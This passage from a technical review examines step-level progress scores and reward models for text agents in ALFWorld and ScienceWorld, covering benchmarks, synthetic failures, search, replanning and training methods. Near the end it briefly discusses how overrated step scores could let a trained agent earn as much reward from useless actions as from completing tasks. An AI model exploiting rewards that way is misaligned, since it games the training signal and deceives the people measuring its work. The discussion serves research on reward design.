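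A test like this can also work for step scores. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* takes the step with the lowest reward as the predicted error and checks it against the labelled one. In the cold-potato attempt, the planner's score falls when the agent puts the potato down. A person might place the error one step earlier, when the agent walked past the microwave. That step has a gain of 0, so any method that looks for a drop in score has trouble with omissions like this one.

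Qi and colleagues also had annotators mark every mistake in 50 failures, drawn equally from five sets of tasks, one of them ALFWorld. They found 381 mistakes in 1,373 steps, so about 28% of the steps contained one. Of the 331 mistakes that were not critical, the agents later repaired 205, or 62%. Another 104 lasted until the end, and 22 went unrepaired but did no harm.

A real failure typically includes several setbacks and recoveries. A good progress score should fall with each setback and rise with each recovery, but RewardPrediction's printed labels never fall.

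### Failures made to order

Collecting real failures takes many attempts, and finding the mistakes in them is hard. The alternative is to spoil a good attempt. *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) used a language model to do this and trained reward models for several kinds of agent, including ones in ScienceWorld.

A language model proposes a task, and an agent attempts it. The agent often does something other than the task, so the model rewrites the goal to describe what the agent achieved, which makes the attempt a success. To get a matching failure, the researchers change some of the actions in the attempt so that it no longer meets the goal. A reward model then learns to score the successful attempt above the altered one.

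These pairs are much harder to tell apart by style, because they can share most of their commands. Having the agent pick up the wrong substance, for example, could turn an attempt to melt ice into a failure. However, the labels are less reliable than those for random failures. If the language model misdescribes what the agent achieved, the goal will be wrong. A changed action may also make no difference to the outcome, as when the agent fetches a different pot. ScienceWorld could catch the second problem, since its score shows whether the altered attempt still succeeds.

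ARMAP's reward model gives one score to a whole attempt. Its pairs don't have labels showing which of the remaining steps were still useful, so they can't directly replace RewardPrediction's step labels.

In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) insert one realistic error into an attempt and record its step and type. The types include repetitive looping, goal drift and misunderstanding the task, and the data include ALFWorld. In the first 21 ALFWorld attempts listed, the earliest error is at step 1 and the latest at step 29. According to *ReCast* (2026), the full set has 12,326 failures, and the researchers kept an inserted error only if it turned a success into a failure.

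That check makes the label trustworthy, because the same attempt succeeded without the error. It also excludes every mistake the agent recovered from and every pointless step that only wasted time. A test for irrelevant actions has to add those steps back, because the predicted reward should stay level on them, or fall and then recover.

### A harder test set

A better test for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld would start with attempts by several kinds of agents, because they fail differently. Small prompted models write many rejected commands, while trained ones mostly repeat themselves. For each simulator, 200 attempts of about 30 commands would come to 6,000 steps, fewer than Fan and colleagues labelled. They should include:

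- partial successes that end in a loop, such as the egg and the fridge door;
- skipped steps, such as the cold potato on the table;
- the right object in the wrong place, such as a hot potato left on a countertop;
- the same rejected command in different words, and `focus on` with a wrong object;
- sensible searches that run out of steps, which are failures without a bad step;
- successes that include needless steps or repaired mistakes.

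Natural attempts won't cover all of these evenly. Researchers could fill the gaps by inserting errors and letting the agent continue, as long as they keep the attempts in which it recovers. They could also add expert solutions to a different task in the same room. These are competent but pursue the wrong goal, so a predictor can't score well on them just by detecting competence. A few random failures should stay in as an easy check.

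Each step needs separate labels for progress and usefulness, because a step can be useful without making progress, such as opening a drawer to look for a potato and finding the drawer empty. Progress ranges from 0 to 1. Usefulness is +1 for a step that advances the task or rules something out, 0 for a harmless step that does neither, and −1 for a harmful step or a pointless repeat.

| Step | Progress | Usefulness |
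|---|---|---|
| First look in a plausible cabinet, which is empty | Stays at 0 | +1 |
| Second look in the same cabinet | Stays at 0 | −1 |
| Taking the potato | 0.17 to 0.33 | +1 |
| Walking to the microwave with it | 0.33 to 0.50 | +1 |
| Opening an unrelated drawer instead | Stays at 0.33 | 0 |
| Putting the cold potato on the table | 0.33 to 0.17 | −1 |
| ScienceWorld: trying a stove and learning that it is broken | No change | +1 |
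| ScienceWorld: focusing on the wrong object | Falls to 0 | −1 |

In ALFWorld, software can label progress by running the planner after every command. In ScienceWorld, the labels could be based on the subgoal score and drop to 0 after an irreversible mistake. People would have to correct the labels for necessary steps that earn no credit, such as fetching a pot.

Software can also find exact repeats and rejected commands. *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure* (2025) uses the simulators' replies to identify failed actions and gives them a return of zero during training. That rule is too crude for a test set because it would penalise the agent that discovers the broken stove.

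Two people should label whether each step of a search was sensible, after reading only the attempt up to that point, without the object's true location or suggestions from a language model. They will probably disagree more than Fan and colleagues' annotators did, since they can't use what happened later to settle unclear cases. But a predictor that scores a live attempt has no later steps to use either. Steps on which the two annotators still disagree after discussion should stay out of the main score.

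The test could keep the distance formula but calculate it separately for each attempt whose progress changes. For steps that change nothing, it should report how often the score rises, which would expose the drifting predictor. AgentErrorBench's 100 ALFWorld failures would be a practical starting point if the original games can be identified from its logs. Replaying the commands through the planner would give every step a progress label, so people would only have to judge usefulness.

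## Do step scores make agents waste fewer steps?

With step scores, agents usually complete more tasks, but most studies report only success, so it is harder to say whether the agents waste fewer steps. An agent can use the scores to choose its next action or decide when to change course, and a training procedure can use them as rewards. Studies often introduce the scores alongside other changes that could also reduce waste.

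### StateFactory's scores in a ReAct agent

Shen and colleagues added StateFactory to a ReAct agent. At every step, a language model picks a shortlist from the admissible actions, three in ALFWorld and five in ScienceWorld. StateFactory then scores the outcome of each candidate:

r = Score(next state) − Score(current state) − λ · [repetition]

The last term subtracts λ only if the action is a repeat. The software adds the scores to the ReAct prompt, and the model makes the final choice. The success rate rose from 34.33% to 55.97% in ALFWorld and from 22.63% to 35.03% in ScienceWorld.

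These are large gains, but the progress scores may have caused only part of them. The shortlist prompt for ALFWorld includes instructions to avoid loops and actions that returned "Nothing happens" or revealed an empty container. The ScienceWorld version includes a warning, absent from the plain ReAct prompt, that focusing on the wrong object loses 100 points. The repetition penalty would also discourage loops even if the progress score never changed.

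The progress score often doesn't change while the agent is searching. Suppose the agent is looking for a potato, and its shortlist contains a new drawer, a new cabinet and a drawer it has already opened. If none of them holds a potato, all three gains in score are about zero, and only the penalty ranks the opened drawer below the other two. Checking a list of past actions would give the same ranking.

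The scores could reduce wasted steps much more if they reflect real outcomes. Shen and colleagues write that StateFactory projects the outcome of each candidate action, but they don't specify whether that outcome comes from a copy of the simulator or a prediction. With a copy, the agent could look into three drawers while using only one step.

Shen and colleagues' ablations measure prediction error, not task success, so they can't separate these causes. Keeping the shortlist and the penalty but setting the progress terms to zero would show what the scores add. Shen and colleagues also claim better planning for agents that use tree search, but they support this with a single case study.

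The success rates also don't measure how many irrelevant actions the agent avoided. In ScienceWorld, an agent could raise its success rate just by no longer focusing on the wrong objects, which would remove few wasted steps.

### Holding the candidates fixed

To isolate the effect of step scores, Gao and colleagues had their trained ALFWorld agent propose four actions at every step and changed only the rule for choosing among them. The scores came from the agent's PPO critic.

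| Rule for choosing the action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Take a single proposal | 54.4% |
| Take the most common of four proposals | 56.9% |
| Take the most common, unless one finishes the task at once | 59.5% |
| Critic, with real outcomes but newly revealed objects removed | 59.1% |
| Critic, with outcomes predicted by an untrained model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with outcomes predicted by a trained model | 66.4% |
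| Critic, with real outcomes | 70.4% |

With real outcomes, the critic beat the majority vote by 13.5 percentage points. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers hid newly revealed objects, so much of it came from seeing, for example, what was in a drawer before choosing to open it. An agent outside a simulator can't do this, so the 9.5-point gain with predicted outcomes is a better guide to what the scores would add there.

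The gain is surprisingly large for a critic that ordered only 57% of action pairs correctly. But the critic was more accurate when the values it assigned to the two actions were further apart. It ordered 53% of pairs correctly in the half with the smallest gaps and 71% in the quarter with the largest. Choosing wrongly between two nearly equal actions does little damage. As in training, such a critic is probably better at preventing serious mistakes than at preventing idle steps.

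Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, used a language model as the judge. Their agent proposes up to eight actions, a model predicts what each would do, and the judge gives each a cost C from 0 to 100, based on expected progress and risk. The weight of each action is proportional to

exp(−C / τ)

where τ controls how much the costs matter. With τ = 10, two actions with costs of 10 and 40 get weights of 95% and 5%. With τ = 50, they get 65% and 35%. The agent sees these weights before it acts, and it took a top-weighted action in 78% to 84% of its decisions.

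Running on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, this agent completed 65.7% of ALFWorld tasks on the first try, compared with 20.1% for ReAct. In ScienceWorld it completed 46.7%, compared with ReAct's 31.1%. With only one candidate action per step, it still completed 60.4% in ALFWorld, so most of the improvement there doesn't come from comparing actions. The agent also predicts outcomes and keeps a memory of earlier tasks, either of which could help.

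The scores did matter when there were eight candidates to sort. Raising τ to 50 cut ALFWorld success to 53.7%, lower than with a single candidate. The same change made almost no difference in ScienceWorld. These comparisons are small, and the gap between one and eight candidates in ALFWorld is only seven tasks out of 134. The method takes 6.72 seconds per step, compared with 0.51 for ReAct. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, it did slightly worse than ReAct in ScienceWorld (32.2% against 34.4%).

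### Changing course after five low scores

Kadu and Krishnan (2026), in *ReflexGrad*, use step scores to detect that an agent's whole approach has failed. After every step, a language model rates the agent's progress from 0 to 10. It reads the task, the last action, and the observations before and after it. The software then applies one of three rules:

- If the last five scores are all below 4, the model diagnoses the problem and writes a plan with one to three subgoals.
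- For five steps after that, the agent follows the plan and the software leaves its instructions alone.
- At all other times, the model revises the agent's written instructions every three steps, using what happened recently.

In one run, the agent has to heat a tomato and tries to use a stove. Its first four steps score 2, 2, 1 and 1. At step 5, the model outputs the diagnosis that heating in ALFWorld requires a microwave. The agent goes to one and finishes the task at step 11.

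With a limit of 15 steps and no worked examples in the prompt, ReflexGrad raised GPT-5's success in ALFWorld from 46.3% to 88.1%, averaged over ten runs of 134 tasks. Qwen3-8B went from 35.1% to 75.4%. Revising the instructions without replanning gave 69.4% for GPT-5 and 61.2% for Qwen3-8B, so revision works better when combined with replanning. ReflexGrad needs about 100 model calls per task on Qwen3-8B. The comparison table lists a published ReflAct result of 80.6%, with one worked example and about 10 calls.

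This is good evidence that replanning helps a stuck agent, but weaker evidence that the progress score picks the right moment to replan. Kadu and Krishnan discuss replanning at fixed intervals but don't report testing it. When they made replanning much easier to trigger, by counting any score below 7 as low, GPT-5 still completed 84.3% of tasks, so precise timing seems to add about four percentage points. Checking for repeated observations might work nearly as well as the progress score, and would take much less computation.

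The rule also means that an agent that starts badly uses up five of its 15 steps before it can replan.

### When the evaluator rewards an irrelevant action

Kadu and Krishnan examined 33 tasks that ReflexGrad failed with Qwen3-8B. In 21, the agent didn't know which appliance or fixture it needed, such as a microwave for heating. In 8, it knew what it needed but didn't reach it in time. The other 4 failed because the evaluator gave high scores to irrelevant actions. Kadu and Krishnan report a false-positive rate of about 3% for the evaluator over some 8,000 calls.

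Mistakenly giving a useless step a high score restarts the count of low scores. If an agent has four low scores and its fifth useless step gets a 6, it needs five more low scores before it can replan.

Isolated errors are fairly harmless. If the evaluator had an independent 3% chance of overrating each useless step, a stuck agent would wait 5.5 steps on average instead of 5. Kadu and Krishnan found that 96% of isolated errors corrected themselves within two steps, and they attribute the four failures to sustained runs of errors.

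A stuck agent goes a whole 15-step attempt without replanning only if at least one score in every five consecutive steps is too high. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 3%, this would happen in about 1 in 1,100 stuck attempts. It happened four times in a single run of 134 tasks, which is far too often for independent errors, so the errors must cluster.

Loops are a likely reason. The evaluator reads only the latest step, so its score can't reflect that the agent has already opened the same fridge three times. If it scores opening the fridge as 6 once, it will probably do so every time. An agent that alternates between opening and closing the fridge would then get a high score on every second step and never trigger the new plan it needs to escape the loop.

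Averaging the last five scores would make the rule less sensitive to a single high one. For example, four scores of 1 and one of 7 average 2.2, still well below 4. Kadu and Krishnan tried an average but rejected it because one very low score among passable ones could trigger replanning, which their rule prevents.

The 3% figure is uncertain. A checklist at the end of the paper derives it from the 4 failures out of 33, which is 12%. Four out of all 134 tasks is 3.0%, so the figure may be the share of tasks that failed because of evaluator errors, not the share of scores that were wrong. Kadu and Krishnan also multiply 3% by five to get a 15% limit on false alarms. But scores that are too high suppress alarms, so the calculation limits how often an error delays a needed alarm.

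### AgentPRM and the cost of a wide search

AgentPRM, from Xi and colleagues, learns both the chance of success after each step (promise) and its change since the previous step (progress). If M is the model's score and Q the target, the loss for one step is

½(Mₜ − Qₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁)]²

with β = 1. Suppose the targets for two consecutive steps are 0.4 and 0.6. A model that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 misses each target by 0.1, and so does one that outputs 0.5 and 0.7. The first part of the loss treats them equally. The second part is 0.04 for the flat scores and 0 for the rising ones, because only the rising ones have the correct gain. This term makes AgentPRM better suited to judging single steps than a model trained on promise alone.

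The targets don't require playing out the rest of the attempt from every step. Xi and colleagues compute them from complete attempts and the model's own scores:

δₜ = rₜ + γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁

Qₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Σ (γλ)ᵏ δₜ₊ₖ

Here r is the simulator's reward, which is zero until the end, and λ is 0.95. If the model's scores rise later in an attempt, earlier steps get some of the credit, and steps further back get less. The target for the last step is the actual outcome. In online shopping, labelling steps by running repeated continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens as this method and produced a less accurate guide for the agent.

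Most of Xi and colleagues' experiments use the scores to search, not to train. The software keeps N partial attempts, tries M next actions from each, and retains the N with the highest scores. These are the success rates in online shopping for an agent based on Qwen2.5-3B:

| Reward model | N = M = 2 | N = M = 4 | N = M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final outcomes | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
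| Trained on promise | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| AgentPRM | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Widening the search kept helping AgentPRM but eventually stopped helping the other two models. With a smaller agent, the outcome-trained model's success rate fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search widened. Xi and colleagues suggest false positives as one possible cause, which is plausible. If a model has an independent 3% chance of overrating each useless action, it has a 9% chance of overrating at least one in a set of 3 and an 86% chance in a set of 64. Since the search keeps the actions with the highest scores, it tends to select the overrated ones.

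Xi and colleagues also used AgentPRM as a reward for PPO in BabyAI and in TextCraft, a crafting game. Training was steadier and reached higher scores than with the other reward models. They didn't test this use in ALFWorld or ScienceWorld. *AttnSR* (2026) includes an adaptation of AgentPRM for ALFWorld that completed 91.97% of tasks, compared with 91.24% for ordinary PPO, a difference of two tasks out of 274.

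Errors in step scores can do lasting damage in training because the agent learns to repeat actions that are scored too high. For example, the invented predictor from the benchmark section adds 0.05 for every useless action. If training rewarded gains in that score, the agent would earn as much from 20 useless actions as from completing the task. *RLAnything* trains its reward model together with the agent, which could help the reward model stay accurate as the agent's behaviour changes.

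### Do trained agents take fewer steps?

Gao and colleagues tested whether the content of step scores improves training. Their agent played 500 ALFWorld games and proposed four actions at each step. A world model predicted the outcome of each action, and the action the critic scored highest became the preferred one. One round of training on these preferences, without any reward for finishing tasks, raised the agent's success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. When a majority vote chose the preferred actions instead, the success rate after training was 56.9%. Both runs used the same data and number of updates, so the critic's scores must have caused the improvement.

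The full method, WM-PPO, uses such comparisons throughout training and gives more weight to those that have proved reliable. It raised success from 63.5% to 87.5% in ALFWorld and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld, with about the same number of real steps in training as PPO. The trained agent more often completed prerequisites before putting an object down or committing to an answer. This suggests that it skipped fewer necessary steps, such as heating a potato before putting it on the table, but it did not necessarily waste fewer steps.

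*AttnSR* does report a fall in the number of steps. It doesn't predict progress. After an attempt ends, it uses the agent's attention, the weights that show which earlier text the model drew on, to trace back from the last step to the steps that mattered. Each earlier step k then gets

0.25 · C · (R − R̄) · pₖ

where R is the outcome, R̄ is a running average of outcomes, C is a confidence between 0 and 1, and the shares pₖ add up to 1. If the average is 0.8 and the confidence is 1, a success distributes a total of 0.05 over its earlier steps, and a failure distributes −0.20. As with GRPO, an irrelevant step in a successful attempt can still earn a small positive reward.

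In ALFWorld, *AttnSR* raised the success rate from 91.24% to 97.08%. A control that gave more reward to later steps, regardless of attention, reached 92.3%. It therefore seems to matter which steps are rewarded, although each result comes from a single training run. In ScienceWorld, the success rate rose only from 28.59% to 30.90%, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the agent took 29.9% fewer steps on average.

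About 70% of those ScienceWorld attempts failed with either method. Unless successful attempts were much longer than failed ones, most of the reduction in steps must have come from shorter failures. Some of that reduction may come from less wandering. But an attempt is also short when the agent focuses on the wrong object, so the average doesn't show how many of the avoided steps would have been wasted.

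Dupty and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of waste in ALFWorld. They penalize the agent for duplicate observations, which requires no learned predictor. Their agent returned to places it had already visited at a rate of 18.9%, compared with 31.5% for the GiGPO agent. It also took about 16% fewer actions and succeeded more often (95.3% versus 89.1%).
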